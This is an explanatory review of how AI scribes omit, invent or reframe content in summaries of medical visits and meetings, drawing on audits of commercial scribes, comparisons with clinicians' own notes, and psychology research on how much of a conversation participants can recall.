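# Can people catch what is missing from an AI summary of a conversation they only remember?

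## What does it mean to check a summary against memory?

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the note for the clinician to sign. About 30 percent of US doctors use one, according to *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in the Oman Observer. Similar software writes up meetings, social-work visits and interviews. The drafts can contain errors, and the usual safeguard is to have someone who took part in the conversation correct the draft before it becomes the record.

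The person checking a summary, here called the *reviewer*, often has only memory to compare it with. *Memory-based review* means checking a summary without access to a recording or transcript of the *source conversation*, the spoken exchange being summarized. How well this works may depend on the kind of error.

### An invented visit

Maria Ortiz, who has high blood pressure, sees Dr. Lee about headaches. Both are fictional.

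1. Ortiz says that her bus was late and that she is tired of the rain.
2. She has had headaches for three weeks, mostly in the morning.
3. She takes ibuprofen for them on most days.
4. Dr. Lee asks about her blood pressure pills, and Ortiz answers that she stopped taking them ten days ago because they made her dizzy.
5. Dr. Lee measures her blood pressure and reads out 158 over 94.
6. Ortiz mentions that her sister had a stroke at 60, and that she has been thinking about it a lot.
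7. Dr. Lee says the headaches might come from the blood pressure, but it is too early to tell.
8. Dr. Lee explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and asks her to take less of it.
9. Ortiz agrees to measure her blood pressure at home for two weeks and phone in the readings.
10. Dr. Lee will review her medication once the readings are in.

The AI scribe then drafts this summary:

> Ms. Ortiz has high blood pressure. She has had morning headaches for three weeks and takes ibuprofen on most days. Today's reading was 158/94. Her sister had a stroke at 60. The headaches come from her high blood pressure. She will take less ibuprofen, measure her blood pressure at home for two weeks and phone in the readings. Dr. Lee will then review her medication. Dr. Lee will also refer her to a neurologist.

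The summary leaves out line 4. This is an *omission*, which means something that was said in the conversation and matters for the summary's purpose but is missing from it. It matters here because a colleague who reads the note will think 158/94 is the patient's blood pressure on treatment, and may decide that the pills don't work.

The mention of the neurologist is a *fabrication*, also called a hallucination, which is a statement that nothing in the conversation supports. The example is realistic. *Doctors increasingly see AI scribes in a positive light, but hiccups persist* (Andrews, 2026) gives the example of a note with a planned referral to a neurologist, or a follow-up in two weeks, that the doctor might never have mentioned.

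The sentence about the cause of the headaches is a *reframing*, a change of certainty, attribution, emphasis or tone that alters the meaning of something that was said. Dr. Lee offered a possible cause, which became a diagnosis in the summary. *For the record*, a review of 57 studies by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), sorts the errors in drafted notes into hallucinations and omissions, with no separate category for reframing.

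### Where the borders run

The summary also omits line 1, but nobody would call that an error, because a summary has to drop most of what people said. As O'Kane and colleagues point out, a transcript should be faithful to the spoken words, while a clinical note requires judgment about what a clinician can safely leave out. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, an observation and interview study, notes that physicians have always been responsible for keeping asides and off-the-record exchanges out of the permanent file. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says clinicians should consider whether information about another person belongs in the record, and remove it if it doesn't. Dr. Lee would have to consider this for the sister's stroke, and would probably keep it, since a family history of stroke is relevant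 to Ortiz's own risk.

The second half of line 6 is harder to judge. Ortiz has been thinking about the stroke a lot, and the summary doesn't mention this. That is fair condensing if the note is meant to guide a prescription, but an omission if it is meant to help the next doctor understand why she came. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh treat such losses as omissions. Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026) reports their finding that notes strip out patients' values, concerns and experience of illness, along with opening chit-chat from which a clinician can learn a good deal. Notes can also leave out doctors' reasoning. In slides on the National Academies website, a rheumatologist quotes the complaint that AI-generated text often lacked the reasons for choosing a particular test, even when it read coherently. Anyone who counts omissions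 must therefore first decide what the note is for, and two careful teams could get different counts from the same note.

An omission also requires that somebody said the thing. If Dr. Lee shines a light into Ortiz's eyes without mentioning it, the scribe has nothing to omit. Heidi (2026), a scribe vendor, tells clinicians to add unspoken observations themselves during review. A note that contains a normal eye examination nobody mentioned is more troubling. The entry might be true, and Dr. Lee would know, but nothing in the conversation supports it. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* uses the term "hallucinated compliance" for standard sections that appear in a note although nobody discussed or performed what they describe.

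A distorted fact gets the topic right but the detail wrong. For example, the summary might have 185 over 94, or have Ortiz still taking her pills. O'Kane and colleagues describe a speech-recognition system that turned an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day into one to wear it for at least ten minutes. FPnotebook, a reference site for clinicians, warns of 8 units of insulin becoming 80. Distorted facts also fit the definition of a fabrication, because nobody said them, and O'Kane and colleagues list the facemask error among the hallucinations. A reframing can keep all the facts but change how firmly someone held them, who put them forward, or how much weight they had.

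A rough test is to ask what would repair the sentence. A distorted fact needs a different number, drug, or yes in place of no. The sentence about Ortiz's headaches needs its "might" back. (One could object that the "might" is simply an omission. It counts as reframing because the point itself is there, with a different meaning.)

The test is less clear-cut for attribution. Suppose Ortiz's husband had come along and said she had stopped her pills, while she insisted she hadn't. Microsoft's *Transparency whitepaper* for Dragon Copilot, a widely used scribe, gives two speakers as the limit for reliable use. The software identifies the clinician as one speaker and groups everyone else together as the other, so a note from that visit could turn the husband's claim into Ortiz's admission. Swapping a name would correct the note, as with a distorted fact, but the error is a reframing because it changes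 only the standing of the claim about the pills, not the claim itself.

### What the reviewer has to remember

Suppose Dr. Lee opens the draft that evening. To check the sentence about the neurologist, she has to read it and judge whether it was really said. Psychologists call this *recognition*. To notice that the pills are missing, she has to remember line 4 without being shown it, which is *free recall*, though the blood pressure reading may remind her.

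Researchers usually measure recall by dividing a conversation into *idea units*, the smallest pieces that carry a thought. Ortiz's answer in line 4 has about three: she stopped the pills, she stopped ten days ago, and they made her dizzy. A doctor who remembers only that she stopped scores one out of three, but that might be enough to catch the omission.

Whether a reviewer notices reframing can depend on the difference between *gist memory*, which is memory for the meaning of what was said, and *verbatim memory*, which is memory for its exact words. The false sentence in the summary will look about right to Dr. Lee if she has kept the gist of line 7 as "probably her blood pressure," but not if she remembers saying "too early to tell." A reviewer can also catch the error without remembering the exact words if the gist she remembers includes the doubt.

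A reviewer's *detection rate* is the share of real errors of a given kind that she notices. To compute it, someone has to know how many errors there were, and a doctor's edits to an ordinary note reveal only the ones she caught. Researchers get around this with *planted errors*, which they put into a text on purpose. Say that 20 doctors in Dr. Lee's position check a draft with the three errors above. If 15 strike the neurologist and 5 restore the pills, the detection rates are 75 percent for the fabrication and 25 percent for the omission. (These figures are as fictional as Ortiz.)

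Detection rates can mislead on their own. A doctor who struck out every sentence would catch every fabrication, but she would also raise many *false alarms*, reports of an error where there is none, such as an objection that the sister was 70. For omissions, a false alarm is a claim that the summary left out something that nobody said. If the reviewer then adds it to the note, she introduces a fabrication.

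### Who checks, and what they have to check with

Clinicians have a duty to review what an AI scribe writes. NHS England requires staff to check the output every time they use a scribe, "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review," and holds them accountable for its accuracy. The Australian general practitioners' college (RACGP) calls for a careful check by the GP in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes*. Ahpra, Australia's regulator of health professions, also calls for checking in its *Case studies*, which list hallucinations and missing information as known errors. Vendors also leave responsibility with the clinician. Enforcement is weaker. Medical Economics reports that the University of California, San Francisco, has no technical mechanism to confirm that a physician has read a note before signing it.

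Timing matters when the check relies on memory. FPnotebook advises review on the same day, while the visit is fresh. The Edinburgh researchers mention reports of clinicians who do not recognize their own notes or remember the patient at the next visit, but Medical Economics describes those reports as anecdotal.

Clinicians are the best-documented group, but other people also check summaries against memory. NHS England wrote its guidance for care staff too, including social workers. Patients also check. Andrews describes a patient whose doctor showed her the AI summary at the end of the visit, and who could reread the note at home. Someone who attended a meeting may get a summary by email and be the only person who notices what is missing. A witness may have to sign a statement that software drafted from an interview.

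Whether any of them can consult the source depends on what the organization keeps. Heidi and Nabla, both scribe vendors, and the Royal Flying Doctor Service (RFDS) in Queensland publish their rules on what they keep. *All you need to know about Nabla's privacy and security features* (Baudelaire, 2023) describes Nabla's rules in more detail. The figures for Dragon Copilot come from Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot*.

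| Organization | Audio | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Heidi (Heidi) | Never stored | 1 day to "never delete"; the default is "never delete" |
| Nabla (Baudelaire) | Never stored in full | 14 days by default |
| Dragon Copilot (Microsoft) | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days |
| UCLA Health (Oman Observer) | 14 days | 14 days |
| Flying Doctors, Queensland (RFDS) | None kept | 45 days |

The spread reflects real differences in practice. Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026) note in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* that vendors share no common standard for handling audio and transcripts. In Teams meetings, the recording, the transcript and the AI recap are separate items, according to Microsoft's *Empowering employees after the call*, so an organization could keep the recap and lose the other two.

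Privacy is one reason to delete recordings. Data protection rules favor keeping no more data than needed, and people whom a patient mentions never agreed to a recording. NHS England offers clinicians sample wording for promising patients, before the visit starts, that the recording will be deleted once the clinician has checked the notes. It allows clinicians to delete the transcript then too, unless they need it to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy.

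Fear of lawsuits is another reason to delete transcripts. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a blog summary of an article in the New England Journal of Medicine, reports that most US institutions, perhaps all, delete transcripts once the notes are final, chiefly because a transcript could surface in a malpractice case. That estimate rests on conversations among colleagues and in professional networks, since institutions don't publish their policies. In Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, James Flynn, a lawyer for health systems, also warns that keeping too much creates legal exposure. Heidi, by contrast, keeps transcripts by default, partly because they may serve as evidence of the consultation.

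Patients may be unable to get a recording even when one exists. On August 7, 2026, a trial judge in Washington state ruled that a patient had no right to the recording of her telehealth visit because the clinic used it for an "administrative purpose," Henry reports in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. By contrast, NHS England treats audio and transcripts as data that patients may request, and a request pauses deletion, but only if the files still exist.

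Most of these periods are long enough for a doctor who checks promptly, and several organizations chose them for that reason. The RFDS keeps transcripts for 45 days to give doctors time to review the record, and Nabla gives a similar reason for its 14-day period. Dr. Lee could probably open a transcript on the evening of the visit, though she may not. If the audio has been deleted, she cannot tell whether the transcript is right. Misrai and colleagues raise this objection to immediate deletion and suggest keeping the audio until the clinician has validated the transcript, or for a short fixed period.

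### Three review situations

Studies of people who check summaries put them in quite different positions, and a result from one position may not carry over to another.

- *Source at hand.* The reviewer can consult a recording or transcript. Dr. Lee with the transcript open is in this situation, and so is a researcher who grades a note line by line against the audio. Memory hardly matters, but time and attention do.
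- *Present, no record.* The reviewer took part in the conversation and has only memory to go on. This is memory-based review. Ortiz is in this situation when she reads the note at home, and Dr. Lee joins her once the files are gone.
- *Never present.* The reviewer did not take part and has no record. A colleague who takes over Ortiz's care can spot a contradiction or an odd dose in the note, but has no way of knowing that she stopped her pills.

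No experiment appears to have planted an omission, a fabrication and a reframing in AI summaries and then asked participants to check them from memory alone. The evidence has to come from studies that differ from that case, and much of the difference is in the reviewer's situation, which a study's description doesn't always make clear. A doctor who could open a transcript with one click but never does is working from memory. An actor who plays the doctor in a scripted visit was present, but may remember the script better than a doctor would remember a real patient's visit.

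## What do AI summaries of conversations leave out, invent or alter?

Auditors look for errors in AI summaries by comparing the summaries with a recording, transcript or script of the conversation. Their counts show what errors Dr. Lee might face in a draft, but not how many she would notice.

Nearly all of this research is on medical notes. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates ranging from 1.47 to 61.6 percent. Some of that spread reflects real differences between systems, but a good deal of it comes from how researchers count hallucinations.

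### A census of three scribes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed count in *One note in three*, running the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes in the summer of 2026. Fifty-seven were recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and the team wrote the other 40, mostly around details that scribes tend to mishandle. The team played audio to scribes B and C and gave scribe A transcripts. Scribe A produced notes in two formats for each consultation, which brought the total to 565. None of the scribes had a patient record.

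An AI model then read every note twelve times. On eleven readings it looked for one known kind of failure, such as a wrong dose or an examination that never took place, and on the twelfth for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors. The team set aside those the model had rated unimportant, which left 5,898. Two models from different companies checked each of these against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject the error if there was any defensible reason to. A third model decided the cases where they disagreed. This left 618 findings, about one in ten of those reviewed. Some are the same mistake found on two different readings, and the team's best estimate is about 265 distinct errors.

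At least one of the surviving errors appeared in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3 percent (95 percent confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6). The rate was 21 percent for Scribe A, 40 percent for B and 42 percent for C. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products because A worked from clean text and the other two from audio. The team's own scenarios didn't inflate the overall rate. Errors appeared in 43.4 percent of notes on the British recordings, compared with 18.3 percent of notes on the scenarios with traps in them.

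How good are the 618 findings? A physician on the team reviewed 21 of them, mixed with 9 errors that the panel had refused and with no label to tell the two apart, and upheld 20 of the 21. An outside clinician did the same with another sample and upheld 12 out of 12. But these two people also accepted all 13 of the refused errors that they saw. Perhaps the panel was much stricter than a clinician would be, or perhaps clinicians tend to agree when somebody hands them a suspected error. The samples can't separate these explanations. (The team builds evaluation software commercially, though none of its products took part in the count.)

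The team sorted the findings into classes that earlier audits had used. Wrong output made up 33.5 percent of the findings, additions 29.3 percent, omissions 23.1 percent, and misplaced or irrelevant text 7.4 percent. The rest fit no class. Additions are fabrications, and so is much of the wrong output. Reframing has no class of its own, so a plan described in the note as already carried out, for example, counts as wrong output.

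The largest group of findings, 111 across 33 consultations, concerns allergies and medication. In one consultation the doctor asked about allergies and got an answer, but the note omits both, though it includes a prescription. In another the doctor allowed up to two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol four times a day, but the note records half that dose. One note lists cetirizine, an antihistamine, instead of Cetraben, a skin cream. A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer when asked about allergies, but the note records a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

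Another 93 findings are invented identities. A patient who gave his name as John Smith became "a 32-year-old woman," and one whose name was inaudible became Gemzar, a brand of chemotherapy. A scribe that takes names from the patient's record would be unlikely to make these errors. In most of a further 44 findings, the scribes guessed which day "yesterday" was, which a scribe with the date of the visit would not need to do. Without these two groups, the share of notes with an error falls from 31.3 to 24.8 percent. But both groups show that the scribes filled gaps in the audio with specific details.

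One error was characteristic of Scribe A: in 22 consultations it left out the diagnosis that the doctor had given the patient. In one of these, the doctor said the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note includes all the advice that followed from this but not the name of the illness. Scribes B and C instead wrote up the patient's account as if it were an examination, in ten consultations where the transcript shows that nobody examined the patient. In one phone call, the doctor said that an examination would normally come at this point but wasn't possible. The note still has a physical examination section, which describes the rash.

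One kind of error didn't fit any of the published classes. In one conversation, a doctor suggested a thumb splint, immediately changed their mind and chose an arm brace, but two of the scribes wrote that the thumb splint had been applied. The doctor did mention the thumb splint, so a search of the transcript would find it. All 11 findings of this kind come from that conversation, so nobody knows how common the error is.

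### How strict the auditor is

The figure of 31.3 percent depends heavily on the instruction to refute. Fox and colleagues took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 proposed errors, and gave them back to the stricter of the two models with the same evidence and settings, but asked it to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model upheld 79.0 percent of the proposed errors, compared with 9.3 percent under the instruction to refute.

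| Reviewer | Instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with an error | Omissions among upheld errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter model | Refute if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| Milder model | Refute if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Both, with a tiebreak | Refute if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Stricter model | Keep if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

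Either a bit more than a quarter of these notes contain an error or nearly all of them do, depending on what counts as an error. The low figure is the relevant one for a hospital that wants to know how often a note is indefensibly wrong, while the high one is more useful to a doctor who wants to sign a note she is happy with. The high figure works out at about nine corrections per note, compared with 1.2 under the panel.

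The choice of model also mattered, though much less. With the same strict instruction, the milder model found an error in twice as many notes as the stricter one. So it is hard to accept any single error rate without qualification, including the census's headline rate, which is close to what the stricter model would have produced alone.

Fox and colleagues also cite a vendor's study of medical notes in which the rate flagged as unsupported fell from 35.2 to 9.1 percent when the researchers treated clinically reasonable inferences as supported. If Ortiz's note in the previous section's invented visit had included "poorly controlled hypertension," a lenient auditor would accept it because 158 over 94 in someone with high blood pressure fits that description, while a strict auditor would object that nobody used those words.

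### Why omissions dominate some audits

Omissions are less than a quarter of the errors in the census. In earlier audits they are well over half.

In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro (2025) turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher read the patient's lines and a medical resident read the doctor's, while one of two commercial AI scribes drafted a note. The residents then reviewed the 44 draft notes and found 127 errors, with at least one in 70 percent of the notes. Omissions made up 83 percent of the errors for one product and 54 percent for the other. Because the residents had taken part in the conversation by reading it aloud, their position is closer to Dr. Lee's than that of most auditors. The count excludes any omissions they overlooked.

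A larger study gave similar results. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of 14 simulated visits to four commercial scribes and a free one. They graded each note against a list of key elements that two clinical experts had drawn up for that visit. On average, 26.3 percent of the elements were missing or wrong, and omissions accounted for 76.3 percent of the errors. About three errors per visit could cause moderate to severe harm. For instance, two scribes left out an aspirin allergy that a pregnant patient had reported. The free scribe did much worse than the others, with 46 percent of the elements missing or wrong.

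The highest share of omissions comes from the oldest study. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) gave ChatGPT-4 the transcripts of 14 simulated visits and a one-line request for a clinical note in a standard format. Fox and colleagues report that the notes had 23.6 errors per case, 86.3 percent of them omissions. The result is now out of date, since the model is several generations old and no scribe company would release a product with such a short prompt.

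The omission share in the census is only 23.1 percent partly because of how the auditors searched. Anderson and colleagues worked down a list of what the note for each visit should contain. Every blank on that list counted as an omission, but they might have missed an invented referral because the list had no line for it. Fox and colleagues had a model search separately for each kind of failure, and omissions were only about 31 percent of the failures it proposed in the sample of 115 notes. As the table above shows, the omission share stayed between 22 and 34 percent whichever reviewer and instruction the team tried, so a more lenient standard alone would not have brought it close to Anderson's figure.

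The refutation panel further reduced omissions' share of the errors. It upheld 32.2 percent of the proposed errors in doses and measured values and 24.6 percent of the fabrications, but only 6.1 percent of the omissions. If it had upheld omissions as often as fabrications, they would have been the largest class. A wrong dose is clearly an error, but to uphold an omission a model has to conclude that the point belonged in the note, and there is nearly always a case for leaving it out. The panel upheld even fewer, 4.5 percent, of the proposed errors in which a note presents a plan or possibility as done or definite. These are one of the main forms of reframing, so the census probably undercounts reframing at least as badly as it undercounts omission.

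An AI auditor reviewed 40 omissions that the panel had rejected. It judged that 26 were rejected because the point was unimportant or unnecessary in that kind of note. It judged three to be real omissions, but a physician who later checked those three agreed with the panel. In ten cases, the missing fact was elsewhere in the note. For example, if the draft of Ortiz's note did not mention her pills under "Medication" but said under "Family and social history" that she had stopped them, the panel would count the fact as present. A colleague who looked only at the medication list would not see it, and some published schemes for marking errors would count it as missing.

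The absence of a patient record has a limited effect on the omission share, which rises only to about 30 percent when the 137 findings about invented identities and dates are excluded. The share also differs by 29 points between the two scribes Biro tested with the same scripts and review method, partly because a quarter of the second product's errors were irrelevant or misplaced text.

Anderson's results suggest that software can capture most of the points that any one scribe omits. All five scribes failed on only 4.3 percent of the key elements, though they all succeeded on just 35.8 percent. The remaining 60 percent were right in some notes and not in others. A doctor who has learned what one scribe tends to omit may therefore have to learn a new pattern when her clinic changes vendor.

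Not all of the errors in the notes come from bad transcription. The four commercial scribes averaged 13.9 errors per transcript, and only about a fifth of those reached the note. Dr. Lee could therefore open the transcript to settle a doubt and find a mistake that isn't in the note. Some information also never reaches the microphone. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, tested a scribe with a camera on simulated medication histories. It got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, and only 10 of those were omissions. Part of that success may not count as avoiding omissions in the usual sense, because a camera can pick up details that nobody said aloud.

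### Per note, per sentence, per error

The unit of counting can change an error rate as much as the standard does. The draft about Maria Ortiz has eight sentences and three errors, and four different figures describe it correctly. Its error rate is 100 percent when counted by note. One of its eight sentences is a fabrication, a rate of 12.5 percent. It leaves out the stopped pills, which are one of the ten lines in the conversation, so its omission rate is 10 percent. Omissions are also a third of its errors.

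The most-cited low error rates come from counting sentences. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had 50 doctors check 450 AI-written notes against the transcripts. Two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The doctors found no support in the transcripts for 191 of the notes' 12,999 sentences (1.47 percent). They marked 1,712 of the transcripts' 49,590 sentences (3.45 percent) as clinically relevant but missing from the notes.

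These numbers, though small, work out to an average of 0.4 invented sentences and 3.8 omitted sentences per note. If no note had more than one invented sentence, 42 percent of the notes would contain one. The true share is presumably lower, since errors tend to cluster, but it could be close to the rates that auditors get by counting notes rather than sentences. The omission rate looks low because the denominator includes everything anyone said, including details as minor as Ortiz's late bus.

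Omissions made up 90 percent of the errors that the doctors in Asgari's study marked, a higher share than in any of the audits above. The doctors classed an error as major if it could change the diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. They classed 44 percent of the invented sentences as major, against 17 percent of the omitted ones. But omissions still accounted for 77 percent of the major errors (286 of 370) because there were so many more of them.

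The pooled rates combine 18 setups whose results varied a great deal, so they don't describe any one scribe. The team, which is affiliated with a vendor, tried each setup on 25 transcripts. A prompt with detailed style rules, such as always documenting whether the patient has drug allergies, produced 10 major omissions and 1 major hallucination, down from 24 and 4 with an earlier version. Having the model first break the transcript into separate facts led to more errors, with 47 major omissions and 25 major hallucinations.

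In the census, 15.4 percent of notes had at least one omission. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, give a per-note figure of 18 percent, based on physicians' reports on their own notes. The agreement may be luck, because the census counted only omissions that survived a hostile panel, while the physicians could report only those they noticed.

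### Notes that people write

How much these error rates should worry a clinic depends partly on how accurate doctors' own notes are. The best evidence on that comes from *How accurate is the medical record?* (Weiner, Wang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers sent actors with hidden recorders to 36 physicians and compared 105 of the resulting notes with the audio. They found 636 errors, and 90 percent of the notes had at least one. Of these errors, 455 were findings the physician left out, and the other 181 were findings from something that never took place.

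That makes omissions 72 percent of the errors, in the middle of the range for AI scribes. A large share of omissions is therefore not unique to the software, and may occur whenever anyone condenses a long conversation into a short record. The physicians' inventions are harder to excuse. American doctors bill partly by what the note contains, and the notes supported 40 bills at the second-highest level, while the audio supported only 23. AI scribes don't bill for visits, though a company could still design one to write notes that support higher billing.

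Clinicians who write their own notes also leave out many of the psychosocial matters, such as stress or trouble at home, that patients raise. Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (the lead author is a different Weiner), filmed 49 visits with 11 clinicians at US Veterans Affairs clinics that used no scribes. When the clinician brought up a psychosocial matter, 92 percent of the notes covered it, compared with 45 percent when the patient did. The loss of patients' concerns that the Edinburgh researchers found in AI notes is therefore not a new problem. Almost half of the notes also had information that should have been in the transcript but that the team couldn't find there. The team suspects it came from templates, which fill a note with standard text before the doctor starts typing.

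Clinicians had already written notes for the consultations used in the census. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a paper mainly about automated checking, the same group (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 of these notes with the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 per note for the British consultations and 7.1 for the American ones. In the British set, missing facts made up 56 percent of the discrepancies of all grades, followed by errors and then by guesses that the clinician had turned into firm statements.

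The gap between 10.7 errors per note for clinicians and the 1.2 that the panel upheld for AI scribes in its sample does not show that the scribes are nine times better. The audit of the clinicians' notes checked whether they kept the facts in the transcript, and a good short note leaves many of those out on purpose. The lenient review of the scribes' notes, which found 8.9 errors per note, is a closer match. The two counts still used different instructions, so they show only that neither kind of note comes close to a full record.

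Several studies have compared AI notes with clinicians' notes, but most rate overall quality and don't count errors. Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration, led by Ashok Reddy, gave recordings of five standardized visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), the clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases, and the AI notes did especially badly on thoroughness, organization and usefulness.

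*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in an outpatient clinic, found the opposite. Across 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments, the AI notes averaged 37.1 points out of 40 and the clinicians' notes averaged 34.6. The AI notes scored higher on thoroughness and slightly lower on accuracy. The results may differ because Reddy's clinicians wrote from a recording for a study, while the clinicians in the trial were writing up their usual appointments. If so, AI scribes may write better notes than doctors usually do, though not as good as doctors are capable of writing. However, 18 pairs are too few to support a firm conclusion.

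The rating scale is another reason for caution. Both studies used versions of the same questionnaire, the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, and Fox and colleagues cite an older study in which two ratings of the same emergency department notes barely correlated (0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement). Notes with many errors can also get high ratings, because a note that omits an allergy can be just as readable. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, rated the notes of six scribes as good to excellent, although none of the scribes consistently produced error-free notes and omissions were among the common errors.

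Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), who all have ties to the vendor, checked for fabrications directly in their comparison, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*. They rated the physicians' notes slightly higher overall. According to Fox, their reviewers reported hallucinations in 31 percent of the AI notes and 20 percent of the physicians' notes for the same visits. Some of those in the physicians' notes may be things the physician saw or already knew but nobody mentioned, an explanation that doesn't apply to a scribe with only the audio.

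### Meetings

Medical notes have an agreed purpose and a fairly standard layout, so auditors have a standard for counting errors. Meeting summaries often have neither, and researchers have more often categorized their errors than measured how common they are. In 2023, Zou and colleagues published a set of dialogues with labels for the utterances that each machine-written summary had missed. When they gave the summarizing models those utterances, the summaries improved a lot, so omission was a large part of the problem. A year later, Kirstein and colleagues had people label 200 machine-written meeting summaries for nine types of error, including omission, irrelevance and poor structure. Both projects studied models that are now well out of date, and there appears to be no audit on the scale of the census for the meeting assistants that companies use today.

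Some of the medical results probably apply to meetings too. Ha and colleagues found that side conversations and extra speakers, both common in meetings, affected the accuracy of transcripts and notes. An error like the one with the thumb splint could also happen in a meeting. For example, someone might propose a March launch and withdraw the idea after a colleague objects, but the summary still says the launch is in March. Anyone who remembers only that the group discussed March might well miss the error.

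## How much of a conversation can a participant recall?

Catching an omission such as Ortiz's stopped pills requires free recall. In experiments on ordinary conversation, people who tried to recall everything within an hour of talking recalled roughly 10 to 30 percent of it. After days or weeks, they usually recalled less. Most of what they recalled was correct. These percentages give a rough idea of how much a reviewer can remember, but they aren't detection rates, because nobody in the experiments was checking an AI summary and the scoring gave a remark about the rain the same weight as one about a drug.

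### How researchers score recall

Researchers record a conversation, transcribe it and divide the transcript into idea units. After a delay, participants say or write everything they remember. The researchers divide these accounts into idea units too and match them with the transcript, usually giving credit when the meaning is right but the words differ. In *Remembering conversation in group settings* (Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024), one man responded to his partner's news about a hockey game with "Oh damn." He later wrote this down as "Oh that's dope," and the researchers counted it as recalled.

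Completeness is the share of the conversation's idea units that someone recalls, and accuracy is the share of the recalled units that somebody said. A person who writes one true sentence about an hour-long meeting has perfect accuracy and almost no completeness. A reviewer will miss omissions if their memory is incomplete and raise false alarms if it is inaccurate.

Accuracy is harder to score than recall. When two coders independently scored part of the 2024 study, they agreed 94 percent of the time on whether a participant had recalled a given idea unit, and 90 percent of the time on whether a recalled unit was accurate. The second figure overstates how reliable the scoring was, because nearly all the recalled units were accurate and the coders would often have agreed by chance. Most of their disagreements were about whether a detail was recalled or extrapolated. One participant remembered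 telling her partner that she had never been to a certain restaurant, and added that she had heard a lot about it. The addition counted as an error because she hadn't said it in the conversation, though it may well have been true. A doctor could make the same mistake by thinking a summary had left out something that she knew about the patient but hadn't heard in the visit.

### Speakers, listeners and overhearers

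Brown-Schmidt and colleagues studied 20 groups of three young adults in a laboratory. Each pair within a group talked for five minutes, with music, television shows or life in Nashville as the suggested topic, while the third person sat about four feet away and played chess against a computer. After all three conversations, the group watched a 20-minute video about astrophysics and then took an unannounced recall test. They had ten minutes per conversation to write down as much as they could, word for word, including who said what.

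The average conversation had 221 idea units. Speakers accurately recalled 29.8 percent of the units they had spoken, addressees recalled 22.9 percent of those spoken to them, and overhearers recalled 12.1 percent. Time probably did not limit recall, since participants wrote an average of 288 words about each conversation and could have typed more in ten minutes.

Participants recalled between 7 and 44 percent of their conversation. One overhearer recalled 38 percent, more than the average participant, and another recalled less than half a percent. So if a clinic relies on memory-based review, some of its reviewers will remember several times as much as others.

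Of the 11,114 idea units the participants wrote, 81 percent matched something in the conversation, 15 percent were comments or extrapolations, and 4.15 percent were wrong. People recalling a conversation thus err as AI scribes do in most audits, by leaving out far more than they add. This would undermine a reviewer's check if the reviewer forgot the same points the scribe left out, but these experiments can't show whether that happens.

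The two people in a conversation also remembered different parts of it. Both recalled 11.5 percent of the idea units, only one of them recalled another 30 percent, and neither recalled the remaining 59 percent. If the partners' memories had been unrelated, the overlap would have been about 7 percent, so some remarks seem to be memorable to both people. But most of the remarks that anyone recalled were recalled by only one partner. So if Ortiz says she mentioned the pills and Dr. Lee doesn't remember it, that is weak evidence that Ortiz is wrong.

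### What a delay does

The older experiments produced lower figures. In 1984, Stafford and Daly had 128 people talk for seven minutes and tested them about five minutes later. On average they recalled 10 percent of the idea units, according to a review by Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018), *How We Remember Conversation*. Individual scores ranged from 0 to 40 percent. In Ross and Sicoly (1979), participants tested after three to four days recalled 5.6 percent of their own statements and 2.6 percent of their partner's.

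Putting such results in order of delay doesn't give a forgetting curve. In *MEMCONS* (2023), by Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues, people recalled more after a week than Stafford and Daly's participants had after five minutes. The topics, the instructions and the way each team divides up a transcript seem to matter as much as the delay.

*Conversational memory* (Stafford, Burggraf and Sharkey, 1987) is a better guide because it tested recall of the same conversations twice. Participants recalled about 10 percent immediately and 4 percent a month later. The loss might have been greater without the first test, because recalling something once makes it easier to recall again.

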